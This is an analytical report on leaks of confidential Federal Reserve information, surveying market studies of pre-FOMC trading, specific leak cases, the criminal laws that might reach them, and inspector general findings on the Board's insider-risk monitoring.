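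Chance is harder to rule out, because anyone who sorts share returns by enough calendars will eventually find a pattern. The best test is new data. When Cieslak and her colleagues added data from the three years after their first draft, the even-week gains were larger than before. But *Changing Patterns over the FOMC Cycle*, a student thesis, found no such pattern from 2017 to 2022. The thesis linked the change to the timing of Board meetings and the direction of interest rates.

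The earlier pattern may still have been real. If shares rose in even weeks because Fed policy was looser than investors expected, the gains should shrink or reverse when policy is tighter, as it was when the Fed raised rates rapidly in 2022. But because the pattern disappeared for six years, it is not a useful measure of how much the Fed leaks now.

Lucca and Moench (2015), in *The Pre-FOMC Announcement Drift*, showed that shares had risen strongly ahead of scheduled FOMC announcements. Most of the rise came in the last 24 hours, when officials are supposed to be silent. The timing made leaks an obvious possible explanation, but they found no such effect in Treasury bonds or money market futures. That counts against leaked rate decisions as the cause, since someone who knew the Fed's next move would be expected to bet on interest rates first.

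Researchers still disagree about why share prices rise in the 24 hours before FOMC announcements. Ying (2020), in *The Pre-FOMC Announcement Drift and Private Information*, found signs of informed trading during those hours, in the same direction as share prices. Quantpedia's *FOMC Equity Drift Occurs in Periods of High Uncertainty* summarises work by Martello and Ribeiro, who found that the rise occurred mostly when investors were already nervous. They think it reflects a fall in uncertainty before the announcement, which could happen without a leak.

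*The Pre-FOMC Announcement Drift* (Liberty Street Economics, 2018) reported that by 2018 the rise in stock prices ahead of Fed announcements appeared only before meetings that ended with a press conference. *The Disappearing Pre-FOMC Announcement Drift* (Kurov, Wolfe and Gilbert, 2020) extended the data to December 2019 and found that the rise had essentially disappeared after 2015, with or without a press conference. Leaks may have become rarer, but calmer markets or traders who had read the research could also explain the change.

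Investors learn most of what they know about interest rates before the Fed announces them. Knox and Vissing-Jorgensen (2026), in *The Effect of the Federal Reserve on the Stock Market*, calculated that the Fed's target rate changes by an average of 0.13 percentage points from one meeting to the next, counting rises and cuts alike. The average surprise in the half hour around the announcement is only 0.02 points. Leaks could explain much of the difference, but so could speeches and economic news, which investors can read as well as the Fed can.

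Vissing-Jorgensen co-wrote the original share-price study, the calendar study and this review, so they do not independently confirm one another. Other researchers wrote the taxi and futures studies, but those measure different things and cover only the period up to 2014.

### Leaks and near-leaks on the record

The best count of leaks comes from before 1994, when the Fed did not announce its decisions straight away. Belongia and Kliesen, whose work Cieslak and her colleagues cite, found that the Wall Street Journal published the essence of the committee's decision within a week of the meeting on 11 occasions from 1989 to May 1993. The committee held about 35 scheduled meetings in that period, so almost one in three decisions leaked. Congress was annoyed, and the Fed began announcing its decisions immediately. The decision had been the most valuable thing to leak after a meeting, and now it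 could leak only beforehand. The argument behind it could still leak at any time.

Some insiders thought the problem continued. In November 2010 Richard Fisher, then president of the Dallas Fed, told the committee about an unnamed former governor who "makes money off of us when he talks and sells", and compared this to insider trading. Cieslak and her colleagues found discussion of leaks in 47 of the 144 transcripts from 1994 to 2011. Policymakers could discuss the same leak at several meetings, so this count shows how often they worried about leaks rather than how many there were.

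Few cases have led to a conviction. One that did involved Robert Rough, a New Jersey banker who was a director of the New York Fed in the early 1980s. Reserve Bank directors are not on the FOMC, but they vote on their bank's proposed discount rate, so they can know about a likely change before the public does. Rough passed such information to Bevill, Bresler & Schulman, a New Jersey dealer in government bonds, and was convicted later in the decade.

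The accidental email of the minutes on the afternoon of 9 April 2013 reached far more people. Most of the recipients worked for Congress or trade associations, but some worked for large banks. They had access to the minutes for most of a day before the public did. The Fed noticed the next morning and published the minutes at 9 am, five hours ahead of schedule.

The Fed's inspector general later examined the embargo system that Bernile, Hu and Tang had found suspicious. Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Should Strengthen Controls to Safeguard Embargoed Sensitive Economic Information* (2016) covered the press room at the Board and an online system that gave reporters remote access. The auditors reviewed the year to March 2015 and watched the press room in operation twice. They tested safeguards rather than looking for leaks, and the period they reviewed began after the suspicious trading in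 the futures study.

The most recent complaint concerns Michelle Bowman, the Fed's vice chair for supervision. On 17 June 2026, hours after an FOMC meeting, she spoke at a private dinner that Bank of America held for its clients. On 9 July, the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington (CREW, 2026) asked the inspector general to investigate. It cited a Wall Street Journal report that Bowman mostly discussed regulation, but also agreed with a guest that Kevin Warsh's press conference that day was "refreshing" and suggested that his new task forces would work with outside experts.

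Bowman said she had not shared her views on monetary policy and had followed all the rules. Two Fed staff members went with her, so there were witnesses.

The dinner took place during the blackout, but the blackout does not ban every appearance, so the complaint depends on whether praising a press conference about interest rates counts as expressing a view on policy. CREW also quoted the communications policy for staff, but Bowman, as a committee member, is covered by a separate policy with similar rules on these points.

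CREW has a stronger argument under the rule on prestige advantages, because Bank of America could offer its clients dinner with its own regulator on the day of a rate decision. The group also asked whether the meal was an improper gift, which may depend on whether Bowman had approval from ethics officials. None of the reported remarks gave guests anything they could obviously trade on, so the dinner is weak evidence of a leak, though it shows how easily officials can end up in situations where one could happen.

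### What this says about frequency, and about individuals

Leaks of some kind were a recurring problem between 1989 and 2012. The newspaper stories, the committee's own complaints and the Medley report support this even without evidence from share prices. The statistical studies make it more likely that other information got out unnoticed, but they can't establish how many leaks occurred per year, because an average over 184 meetings would look much the same whether a little information escaped every two weeks or a lot escaped a few times. There is very little evidence either way for the years since 2017.

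The studies are even less useful for judging a particular person. Suppose someone from the New York Fed and someone from a bank got out of taxis at the same restaurant just after an FOMC meeting. If such coincidences rise by 50% to 100% around meetings, only a third to a half of them are extra, and the rest would have happened anyway. Even an extra one may be a lunch between friends or part of the Fed's normal work.

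The calendars identify individual governors, but a governor's call to a Reserve Bank president is not evidence that either of them later spoke to an investor. The futures data do not identify anyone.

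## When is it a crime to leak or use a regulator's information?

No single US criminal law covers every leak from the Federal Reserve. Prosecutors have to choose among laws written mostly for other purposes, and each requires proof of something that a leak may not involve. The leaker's employer also matters, because the Board's staff are federal employees, but each Reserve Bank is a separate corporation that hires its own people. Gross and Lacker both worked for Reserve Banks.

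| Law | What a prosecutor must prove, in outline | Does it reach Reserve Bank staff? | Longest prison term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of government property (18 USC 641) | Someone knowingly took a record or "thing of value" of the United States | Yes, it applies to anyone | 10 years, or 1 year if worth $1,000 or less |
| Conspiracy to defraud the United States (18 USC 371) | Two or more people agreed to obstruct a government function by dishonest means, and one of them acted on it | Yes | 5 years |
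| Trade Secrets Act (18 USC 1905) | A federal officer or employee disclosed a firm's business secrets without legal authority | Doubtful | 1 year |
| Bank examiner law (18 USC 1906) | An examiner disclosed borrowers' names or loan collateral at a bank they examined | Yes | 1 year |
| Insider trading (Rule 10b-5) | Someone breached a duty of confidence by trading securities on important secret information, or by tipping a trader for personal benefit | Yes, if they owed such a duty | 20 years |
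| Dodd-Frank commodities rule | A federal employee or agent used market-moving information for personal gain, or anyone stole it for trading | Yes for theft, arguable otherwise | 10 years |
| Economic espionage (18 USC 1831) | Someone took a trade secret, knowing or intending that this would benefit a foreign government | Yes | 15 years |
| False statements (18 USC 1001) | Someone knowingly lied about something important in a federal matter | Yes | 5 years |

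### Can anyone steal a regulator's information?

Gross and Bansal pleaded guilty to theft of government property under section 641. The statute applies to anyone, so it did not matter that Gross worked for a Reserve Bank or that Bansal had left one. It also suited their case because confidential supervisory information (CSI) belongs to the Board. Because the charge was a misdemeanour, prosecutors did not have to show that the documents were worth more than $1,000.

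It is hard to say whether information counts as a thing of value. Stealing a laptop deprives the government of it, but Gross emailed copies and the Fed still had the originals. Both men pleaded guilty, so no court had to decide the question in their case.

The leading decision, the Second Circuit's *United States v. Blaszczak* (2022), is about Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. According to the court, Christopher Worrall worked at the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which sets the programme's payment rates. Between 2009 and 2014 he told David Blaszczak, a former CMS employee who advised hedge funds, about unannounced rate changes. Blaszczak passed the information to partners at the hedge fund Deerfield, including Theodore Huber and Robert Olan. Deerfield profited by betting against the shares of companies that would lose money from rate cuts.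 Another hedge fund client of Blaszczak's made similar bets.

The jury acquitted all four men of insider trading under the traditional securities law, but convicted them all of stealing government property and of wire fraud, which means using electronic communications in a scheme to obtain money or property by deception. It also convicted everyone except Worrall under a newer securities fraud statute, 18 USC 1348. Every conviction for a completed crime therefore depended on the agency's plans being property or a thing of value.

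In *United States v. Blaszczak* (2019), the Second Circuit upheld the convictions by two votes to one. The majority relied on *Carpenter v. United States* (1987), in which the Supreme Court held that the Wall Street Journal owned the contents and timing of its forthcoming columns. The majority reasoned that CMS likewise had a right to keep its plans confidential and spent time and money doing so.

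In *Kelly v. United States* (2020), the Supreme Court overturned the fraud convictions of New Jersey officials who had closed lanes to the George Washington Bridge to punish a mayor. The Court reasoned that the officials had interfered with a regulatory decision and had not set out to take property. It then sent *Blaszczak* back to the Second Circuit, where the Justice Department reversed its position and argued that confidential government information must typically have economic value "in the hands of the relevant government entity" to count as property. The department took a related view of "thing of value" in section 641 and conceded that the Medicare plans met neither test.

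In December 2022 the Second Circuit agreed, again by two to one. One judge from the 2019 majority was no longer on the panel, and Amalya Kearse, who had dissented in 2019, wrote for the court. She gave weight to the prosecutors' decision to drop the charges but also reached the same result independently. She reasoned that CMS sells nothing, that the leak took no money from it directly, and that it could still adopt, change or abandon the plan afterward. She also argued that if altering a regulation does not take government property, learning about it early can't either.

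Richard Sullivan, the dissenting judge, answered that the hedge funds needed the regulation to stay the same until they had traded, and had no wish to alter it. He saw no reason to treat a medical device maker's secret costs as property but not the government's secret payment rate for the same device. He also warned that insiders could now sell government secrets to the highest bidder.

Sullivan has the better argument about *Kelly*, because obtaining a secret is much more like taking something than closing a traffic lane is. Kearse's stronger point is about what the owner loses. A leak deprives a newspaper of news it could have sold, while a regulator loses control over timing and may face a burst of lobbying. The regulator's harm is real but harder to describe as lost property.

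The court made an exception for its ruling in *United States v. Girard* (1979) that the names of drug informants were a thing of value to the Drug Enforcement Administration. Kearse reasoned that the theft of such names would let suspects hide evidence and would endanger informants.

### Would the charge against Gross and Bansal still work?

Leaking or using the draft framework on risk management was probably not a crime. It was an unpublished plan for how the Fed would examine banks, and the Fed could still issue, rewrite or drop it after the leak. Kearse described the Medicare plans almost exactly this way. The same doubt applies to the Fed's internal surveys of banks' practices.

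Section 641 protects things of value of the United States, and Bank A's examination reports are harder to fit into that category. They would normally contain the bank's own figures, weaknesses and plans. A rival might pay for those, but their commercial value belongs mainly to the bank. The Fed does not sell examination reports or compete with the banks it examines. Prosecutors could instead treat Bank A as the victim of wire fraud, but they would then have to explain how Gross obtained the bank's property by deception when he deceived his own employer rather than the bank.

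A case at the FDIC suggests that the charge would fail even if the information included the bank's secrets. Aytes, an employee, worked in the office that plans for the failure of the largest banks. Those banks must file "living wills" there, which the Justice Department described as containing confidential information. Aytes took paper and electronic copies of four banks' plans, and a jury convicted her under section 641 in 2018. The trial judge acquitted her the next year, and the government appealed. It dropped the appeal in April 2021 because, as the Second Circuit later recounted, the department had concluded that her charges were "not meaningfully distinguishable" from those in *Blaszczak*.

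This is strong evidence of how prosecutors read the law, though no appeals court ruled on Aytes's documents. It also weakens the argument that Gross stole records, whatever the information was worth. Prosecutors could make that argument because Section 641 mentions a "record" separately from a "thing of value", but Aytes took physical records and the department still dropped her case.

Prosecutors have a better argument under *Girard*, because bank examination is partly an investigation, and a bank that has seen the examiners' framework can hide problems or prepare its answers. But nobody's safety was at risk, and the judge who sentenced Bansal described the documents as innocuous.

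Prosecutors would probably do better to charge Gross and Bansal with conspiracy to defraud the United States, which does not require any property to be involved. The Second Circuit threw out the conspiracy convictions in *Blaszczak* because the jury might have based them on the invalid theft theory, but it found enough evidence for a new trial on the remaining theories. A secret agreement between two people to get round the Fed's confidentiality rules fits the offence fairly well. The offence is also a felony, so a conviction today could bring both men a heavier sentence than they faced in 2015.

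The Second Circuit's ruling binds federal courts in New York, Connecticut and Vermont. Judges elsewhere, including in Washington and Richmond, can disagree with it, but the Justice Department's position applies to its prosecutors everywhere.

### Laws about disclosure itself

Two older statutes punish disclosure without requiring theft or trading, but both are narrow.

The Trade Secrets Act protects what the government learns about private firms, such as their trade secrets, operations, profits and losses. That would include Bank A's examination reports but not FOMC information, which concerns the government's own plans. The act applies mainly to an "officer or employee of the United States or of any department or agency thereof", according to the text in TRAC's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*. It also names a few other groups, including anyone acting on behalf of the Federal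 Housing Finance Agency, but not people acting on behalf of the Board. A prosecutor could argue that a Reserve Bank examiner using the Board's delegated powers is in effect a Board employee, but that omission gives the examiner a good counterargument. Bansal, who had left the Fed, could be liable only for helping or conspiring with someone the act covers.

The bank examiner law avoids that problem. It applies to any examiner, "public or private", according to the text in CustomsMobile's *Disclosure of information from a bank examination report*, marked as checked in November 2026. But it bans only the disclosure of borrowers' names and loan collateral, and only for banks that the examiner has examined. An examiner could reveal a bank's rating, its weak management and its regulator's plans without breaking this law. The law also allows disclosure to the bank's own officers, or with written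 permission from the appropriate regulator or the bank's board. FindLaw's *Disclosure of information from a bank examination report* lists further exceptions for court orders and demands by Congress. No published account says that Gross's documents named borrowers, so there is no clear basis for charging him under this law.

### Tips, trades and personal benefit

Insider-trading law targets trading and tips that lead to it. The Goldman leak involved neither, as far as the published evidence shows. Goldman used Fed papers to impress clients and win advisory work. The law is more relevant to the Medley leak, because Medley's readers were investors.

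Judge John Walker set out the elements of the crime in a separate opinion in *Blaszczak*. The person who leaks, called the tipper, must disclose important nonpublic information, breach a duty of confidentiality, and do so for a personal benefit. The benefit need not be money, and an intention to benefit the recipient can be enough. The person who trades on the tip is guilty only if they know about both the breach and the benefit. In a civil case, they need only have had reason to know.

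These requirements would make the Medley leak very hard to prosecute as insider trading. There is no public evidence that Lacker received anything for his silent confirmation. Prosecutors would also have to prove that a client who read the report knew an official had breached a duty and benefited from it. Medley based its reports partly on conversations with officials, many of them lawful, so buying a report does not prove that the client knew this.

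The benefit test is not a practical obstacle for prosecutors when the insider trades personally. Robert Brian Thompson, an examiner and senior manager at the Richmond Fed, pleaded guilty to insider trading and to making false statements about his trading to the Reserve Bank, according to the Justice Department's *Former Senior Manager of Federal Reserve Bank of Richmond Pleads Guilty*. His case, which rested on his trading and not on the theft of documents, shows that prosecutors can use these laws against Reserve Bank staff.

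Dodd-Frank, the 2010 financial reform law, added a rule for trading in commodities, futures and swaps (contracts whose payout depends on a price, rate or event). It is often called the Eddie Murphy rule, after the film *Trading Places*, in which traders try to profit from a stolen crop report. The rule bars federal employees and agents from using market-moving government information for personal gain in these markets, or passing it on for personal gain to help someone else trade. A separate clause bars anyone, whether or not they work for the government, from stealing or misappropriating such information and then trading on it or passing it to a trader. That clause does not mention personal gain.

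The rule fits a leaked interest-rate decision well because traders bet on the Fed's decisions through interest-rate futures. Under the theft clause, a prosecutor would still have to show that the person misappropriated the information and meant to help someone trade, and an official who talks carelessly to an analyst does not have that intent.

### The STOCK Act and political intelligence

Congress passed the STOCK Act in April 2012, six months before Medley's report. The act is best known for confirming that insider-trading law applies to members of Congress. It also states that executive branch employees owe a duty of trust and confidence to the government and the public. This makes a breach easier to prove, but the act leaves the personal-benefit test in place.

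The act uses the civil service law definition of an executive branch employee, so it covers the Board's staff but probably not a Reserve Bank's. This gap matters less in trading cases, because Reserve Bank staff promise to keep information confidential and a prosecutor can base the duty on that promise.

The Senate had voted to go further and make political intelligence firms register much as lobbyists do, as Senator Chuck Grassley proposed. The final act replaced this requirement with a study. For the study, political intelligence meant information that someone gets directly from an executive branch employee, a member of Congress or congressional staff, and supplies for pay to a client who intends to use it for investment decisions. Read literally, this definition would not cover information from a call to the president of the Richmond Fed.

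The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, delivered the study in 2013. It could not say how common the sale of political intelligence was, and thought it would be extremely difficult to measure how often investors relied on a single piece of it. Selling political intelligence remains lawful in itself. The public would have learned from registration that Medley was in the business, but Medley's customers already knew that. Registration would have helped investigators only if firms also had to record which officials they spoke to and when.

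### Trade secrets and false statements

Economic espionage law might avoid the property problem. It defines a trade secret as information that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect and that gains economic value from being unknown to others who could profit from it. This definition depends on the secret's value to others, whereas the Justice Department's test after *Kelly* depends on its value to the agency. Advance knowledge of a rate decision easily meets the trade secret definition.

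Prosecutors used this theory against John Rogers, a former Board adviser accused of passing Fed secrets to China. American Banker's *Former Federal Reserve advisor indicted for economic espionage* reported that the indictment treated information belonging to the Board and the FOMC as trade secrets. But the 38-month sentence Rogers received in July 2026 was for lying to the inspector general's investigators, according to the Justice Department's *Former Adviser to Federal Reserve Board of Governors Sentenced to Federal Prison*. The theory is also of little use in a domestic leak, because prosecutors must prove that the defendant intended or knew that the offence would benefit a foreign government. A companion offence covers ordinary commercial theft of trade secrets, but only those related to a product or service in commerce. That might include a bank's pricing model but probably not the Fed's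 policy options.

Prosecutors can often prove a false statement more easily than the leak behind it. They must show that investigators asked a clear question and that the speaker knowingly gave a false answer, but they do not have to value the information or find someone who traded on it. Lacker admitted that he had not given the internal review a full account of his call with Schleiger, but an incomplete answer is not necessarily false. Nobody outside the investigation can tell whether his was false without the exact questions and answers. The usual five-year deadline for charging someone over statements made in December 2012 passed in December 2017.

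### Rulings and bills since 2022

Later rulings have mostly made it harder to treat information as property. In *Ciminelli v. United States* (2023), the Supreme Court held that depriving someone of information they need to make an economic decision is not wire fraud. In *Blaszczak II*, the law firm Akin Gump had asked whether the reasoning in *Blaszczak* might extend to private companies' secrets. The Second Circuit moved in that direction in *United States v. Chastain* (2025). It overturned the conviction of a manager at OpenSea, an online marketplace for digital collectibles, because the jury could have convicted him without finding that the secret had commercial value to the company.

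Prosecutors still bring cases when the information clearly helps someone win money. They have charged Michele Spagnuolo, a Google engineer, with commodities fraud, wire fraud and money laundering over more than $1.2 million in profits on Polymarket, a website where people bet on future events. The Justice Department's *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading* describes the information as Google's confidential business information, so the case fits the *Carpenter* model better than a leak from a regulator does.

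The prosecution of Gannon Van Dyke, a former special forces soldier, concerns the government's own secrets. Prosecutors accuse him of making more than $400,000 on Polymarket by betting that Nicolás Maduro would lose power in Venezuela, after helping to plan the raid that captured Maduro. Fisher (2026) reported in *Manhattan judge considers whether ex-special forces soldier's prediction market bet* that the charges include insider trading, theft of classified information and wire fraud.

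At a hearing on 7 October, Van Dyke's lawyers argued that the bet was gambling and not a swap, because a swap must be directly connected to an economic outcome. Judge Margaret Garnett seemed sceptical and mentioned Venezuela's oil wealth. The defence also said the wire fraud charge had no victim, which resembles the question in *Blaszczak* of whose property the defendants took. Garnett did not say when she would rule, and set the trial for 7 December. Even if the swap argument succeeds, it would help a Fed insider less, since a bet on interest rates has an obvious economic outcome.

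Bills in Congress have also focused on trading. The House passed an Insider Trading Prohibition Act in 2019 and 2021 that would have defined the offence in statute, but the Senate did not pass it. In January 2026, Representative Ritchie Torres introduced a bill to stop federal officials from using inside information on prediction markets. Neither bill would have covered the Goldman leak, where the benefit was advisory work.

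### Why regulators can punish what prosecutors cannot

The Board could punish Goldman or Jiampietro without putting a value on its documents. Under Judge Whang's reading of the Board's rule, it also did not have to prove that Jiampietro knew the information was protected. It had to meet only the civil standard of proof, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. NYDFS could punish Goldman for poor supervision even though prosecutors never charged the firm with a crime.

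These powers cover banks and the people connected with them, so the Board can end a banker's career but has no similar power over a policy intelligence firm or a hedge fund. Medley would have lost little from a ban on working in banks. If Medley's analyst and clients committed no crime and broke no trading rule, the Fed's main remedy was to stop its own officials from talking to them.

Gross's conviction also brought an automatic ban. If prosecutors can no longer rely on section 641 to get such convictions, the Board will have to negotiate a ban or prove its own case, as it spent more than five years trying to do with Jiampietro.

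### The case against a broad crime of leaking

Defence lawyers had warned about the 2019 *Blaszczak* ruling from the start. The National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers said in *United States v. Blaszczak* that the ruling turned fraud and theft laws into "official-secrets acts", a kind of general law the United States does not have. If secrecy alone made information property, an agency could make leaking a document a crime by stamping it "confidential". Neiman, Werle and Lewis argued in *United States v. Blaszczak* that section 641 would become an all-purpose tool for prosecuting leaks. Jeffrey Wada, an audit inspector convicted of leaking inspection plans to the accounting firm KPMG, also filed a brief supporting the defendants.

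A broad reading of Section 641 could also expose reporters to prosecution, because the section punishes people who receive stolen government property and keep it for their own use or gain, knowing that it was stolen. The Wall Street Journal's article about how Bernanke won support for QE3 drew on many Fed insiders. On that reading, each of them might have stolen the committee's deliberations, and the reporter might have received them. The Supreme Court has protected the press when it publishes truthful information that a source obtained illegally, but this constitutional defence helps only after an investigation has begun, and it does not protect the source.

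Whistleblowers face the same legal risk. In September 2014, while Gross was still sending documents to Bansal, news organisations published recordings that Carmen Segarra, a former New York Fed examiner, had secretly made of meetings about supervising Goldman. Her recordings also contained confidential material, and they contributed to a public debate about whether the Fed was too lenient. Federal law protects Reserve Bank employees from retaliation if they report wrongdoing to a banking regulator or the attorney general, but not if they give recordings to the press.

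Walker was also concerned about analysts, who need to know in advance which conversations are illegal. He noted that the threat of prosecution gives prosecutors strong leverage in plea bargaining even when the law is uncertain. Gross and Bansal pleaded guilty to an offence whose central element the government later interpreted much more narrowly.

These arguments show that secrecy is a poor test for a crime, though they don't excuse what Gross and Bansal did. The test treats an examiner who helps a friend win business the same as one who exposes a failing regulator. Congress could write a narrower offence for people who knowingly supply or use a regulator's confidential information for private commercial advantage, and explicitly protect reports to Congress, inspectors general and the press. The law would need to name Reserve Bank staff, and it would still not cover an official who stays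 silent when an analyst guesses correctly.

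## How well does the Federal Reserve detect leaks by its own staff today?

The Board's monitoring software often flags employees who copy or send out protected files. Officials are weaker at finding out afterwards what the employee took and whether it mattered. In 2022 a departing employee set off more than 8,000 alerts in little over a month, and the Board took no action. In 2024 another set off 279 in the 90 days before retiring, and the inspector general's office heard about it a year later.

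Most of the evidence comes from reports that the Federal Reserve OIG published in 2025 and 2026. The broadest, *The Board Needs a More Robust Insider Risk Management Program* (July 2026), concluded that the Board did not manage insider risk "proactively or effectively". Insider risk means the likelihood and effect of harm, deliberate or not, by someone with authorised access. The report did not assess the Reserve Banks' own programmes, which is a large gap because Gross and Lacker both worked for Reserve Banks.

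### Four programmes and few staff

Four parts of the Board handle incidents involving insiders, each for a different kind of information:

| Programme | What it covers | Dedicated staff | Official in charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Insider threat programme | National security secrets | 3 part-time | Chief operating officer |
| IT division's incident response | Security incidents involving Board information, including personal data | 5 full-time | Chief information officer |
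| FOMC Secretariat | FOMC information at the Board and across the system | 0.35 of a full-time post | FOMC secretary |
| Supervision division | Confidential supervisory information (CSI) at the Board and the Reserve Banks | 1 full-time | The division's own chief information officer |

None of the four programmes has its own budget. The programme for FOMC information, which includes the most market-sensitive material the Fed holds, gets the equivalent of about 14 hours of staff time a week. The programme is stronger than that figure suggests, because the Secretariat and the supervision division rely on the IT division's tools to detect suspicious emails, unusual activity and protected files being sent out. The supervision division's programme moved into the IT division in March 2026.

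No official or committee is responsible for all four programmes. The most serious incidents should go to a Core Response Group, which includes the chief operating officer, the general counsel and the inspector general, and advises the governor in charge of administration. But only the programme for national security secrets has clear thresholds for referring a case to the inspector general or the FBI. Staff who want to report a possible incident must choose among three forms, depending on the type of data.

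The FOMC's own rules are stricter and require a referral to the inspector general for any possible breach, but someone must first decide that a breach is possible. The IT division's manual gives its analysts no steps for escalating an alert about the potential removal of FOMC information, according to Federal Reserve OIG's *The Board Can Strengthen Its Process to Monitor and Mitigate International Travel* (2026), so each analyst decides alone whether to escalate it.

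The analyst also has no list of critical assets, because the Board has never agreed on what they are. Critical assets are the information, systems, people and facilities whose loss would severely damage the Board. When the inspector general's staff asked senior officials to identify them, they got several answers, including Class I FOMC information, the global dollar payment system, banknotes and the accounts the Fed keeps for foreign central banks. Another federal financial regulator, which the inspector general's office does not name, keeps a list of its critical information and uses it to judge how serious an incident is.

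In November 2016 the inspector general's office recommended that the Board assess the risks to sensitive but unclassified information and adopt an agency-wide strategy. The Board still had no such strategy in July 2026, though in November 2024 it had hired an outside firm to draft one. The firm reported that the academic character of the Board's work and the benefits of dealing with foreign colleagues had fostered a culture in which staff saw warning indicators as punitive or unnecessary. A senior official told the inspector general's staff that the Board had resisted a comprehensive programme because the existing arrangement let each division respond according to its own needs.

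The divisions have a point, because an economist's managers know which files the economist needs, and a central security office may not. The inspector general's office also compared the Board with lists of recommended practices and a single peer, but did not compare leak rates, so its findings can't show that regulators with a central programme leak less. The Board's handling of particular employees is better evidence against its arrangement.

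Wider security problems make leaks harder to detect. The Federal Reserve OIG's *2025 Audit of the Board's Information Security Program* (2025) lowered the Board's rating from level 4 to level 3 on a five-level scale. Level 4 is the standard for an effective programme, so the Board's was judged "not effective". Eleven of the Board's 13 divisions have their own IT groups, and only 48 of its 88 full-time cybersecurity staff report to the chief information officer. The Board also enforced its data protection policies inconsistently between laptops and Board-issued phones, which employees may use for personal business.

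### Many people can open the files

In January 2026, about 12% of the Board's employees held a national security clearance, while 39% were eligible to see FOMC information and 56% were eligible to see CSI, the two kinds of information that leaked in 2012 and 2014. One person can belong to all three groups, so the shares cannot be added together. They exclude the staff of the Reserve Banks, who carry out most examinations.

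The Board most closely checks the smallest of these groups, people with a security clearance. Only they have to take training on insider risk or report their personal trips abroad. An economist who works on the FOMC's policy options without a clearance is exempt from both. The Fed's most valuable secrets are mostly not classified for national security, so that economist may know more of them than a colleague with a clearance.

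CSI is even more widely available among the people who supervise large banks. Michael VanHuysen, an associate inspector general, described their shared computer system, OASIS, in a February memo, *Results of Scoping of the Evaluation of the Board's Practices and Controls* (VanHuysen, 2026). Starting in 2023, OASIS replaced several older systems, and about 2,500 Board and Reserve Bank employees could use it in July 2025. Staff who supervise the eight most important institutions can open files on 173 other large and foreign institutions, and staff who supervise those 173 can open files on the eight, whether or not their work requires it.

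Officials gave three reasons for this: examiners often review the same topic at many banks, they should give similar banks consistent messages, and they need information quickly. VanHuysen accepted that the first reason might justify open access for some examiners within their own group of banks, but not access to the other group's files. Several people at the Board also told the inspector general's staff that access should be narrower.

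Examination teams can lock their most sensitive documents in restricted folders, but they had set up such folders for only 193 (7%) of the 2,755 examinations and other supervisory events that began in 2024 and 2025. The Board had never told them which documents belonged in them. Once a year, a reviewer checks whether each Board user still needs access, but the reviewer does not know what all the users do and has to write to hundreds of them to ask.

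Open access increases the damage one person can do. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which the same inspector general oversees, declared a major breach in 2023 affecting about 256,000 consumers and 46 institutions. The employee who caused it had access to documents unrelated to the job. Broad access also makes misuse harder to recognise, because opening the file of a bank one doesn't work on is not unusual. If examiners could open only the files of banks they worked on, an attempt to open another bank's file would stand out.

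The Board's classification standard also has no category specific to CSI, as the Federal Reserve OIG noted in the 2025 audit. Bank examination papers can carry broader markings, as the ones Gross sent to Bansal did, but these do not identify a file as containing CSI to monitoring software or an analyst.

### More than 8,000 alerts in 2022

In 2022 an employee told the Board that they planned to leave. The IT division then warned the employee's division that the employee had triggered over 8,000 data loss prevention alerts in a little over a month, or roughly 200 or more a day. These alerts are automatic warnings that a user may be moving protected files out of the organisation's systems. The employee had also uploaded 45 gigabytes of data to an unsecured cloud service during that time.

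The activity continued after the warning. The employee also emailed files to recipients in China. Staff from IT, the legal division and records management discussed the matter with the employee's division, which decided that the employee had been doing routine work. The Board took no action. Nobody convened the Core Response Group, which would have alerted the inspector general.

The division may have been right. Board economists write papers with academics abroad, including in China, and email them data and drafts. A researcher who is about to leave has good reason to send co-authors the files for unfinished projects. Forty-five gigabytes could hold hundreds of thousands of confidential documents or a few large public datasets. The number of alerts is also a poor guide to how serious the transfer was, because copying one folder may trigger an alert for every file in it. The Federal Reserve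 OIG did not report that any of the files were confidential or that the employee had done anything wrong.

The way the Board reached its answer is harder to defend. The employee's managers were the best people to explain the work, but they also had an interest in hearing that nothing had happened under their supervision. Somebody outside the division could have opened a sample of the files, asked who the recipients were and compared both with the employee's projects. In several of the incidents it described, the office thought the Board should have made further inquiries before the employee left. Once an employee has left, the Board can no longer discipline them or take away their access, and it may struggle to get files back.

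Another incident in the same report involved Fed forecasts and economic analysis, including confidential briefing books for people recently nominated as governors. The office named no one and did not link this case to the one in 2022. These books are useful to an outsider because they collect what the Board's staff think a new governor needs to know.

### The retirement of July 2024

The inspector general's office began an audit of how the Board handles departing staff in March 2025. Four months later it learned of an employee in the Division of International Finance who had retired in July 2024 after expressing a "desire to remove files". The office published its findings on 28 September 2026. FedScoop's *Fed employee repeatedly removed sensitive files, watchdog finds* (2026) sets out what the auditors pieced together:

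- In 2021, security staff found that the employee had copied hundreds of FOMC files to an unencrypted USB device. The employee said they had thought it was encrypted. A supervisor told them to use an encrypted one, but nobody made a written record.
- In 2023, the employee tried to send classified FOMC information to a personal email account. The Board's systems blocked the message, and the employee called the attempt inadvertent.
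- Later in 2023, alerts suggested that the employee had copied 83 sensitive FOMC files to an unencrypted USB device. The Board decided that these alerts were false positives and that the files were publicly available. Nobody repeated the rule about encryption.
- In the last 90 days before retirement, the employee set off 279 alerts. Of these, 111 potentially involved sensitive FOMC material and another 40 possibly involved restricted Board documents.

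Derby (2026) reports in *Fed watchdog flags apparent data breaches by retiring staff member* that by the end the employee was printing documents, emailing material to several personal addresses, copying data into a notepad application and moving files to a USB device. Some of the alerts came three days before the employee took a personal trip to a "restricted" country, which the Board defines as one that poses a definite and serious threat to its information. The employee later took a separate month-long trip abroad. Derby also reports that the employee had not sought approval to remove anything, despite knowing the procedure and having received earlier warnings.

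"Classified" here probably refers to the FOMC's own three classes of information, not to espionage. In its travel report, the Federal Reserve OIG mentioned what appears to be the same incident and said that the employee held no security clearance. The employee therefore did not have to report the trip, and the Board did not know about it in advance. As a result, the people who could see the alerts did not know about the trip, which was the fact most likely to make them look again.

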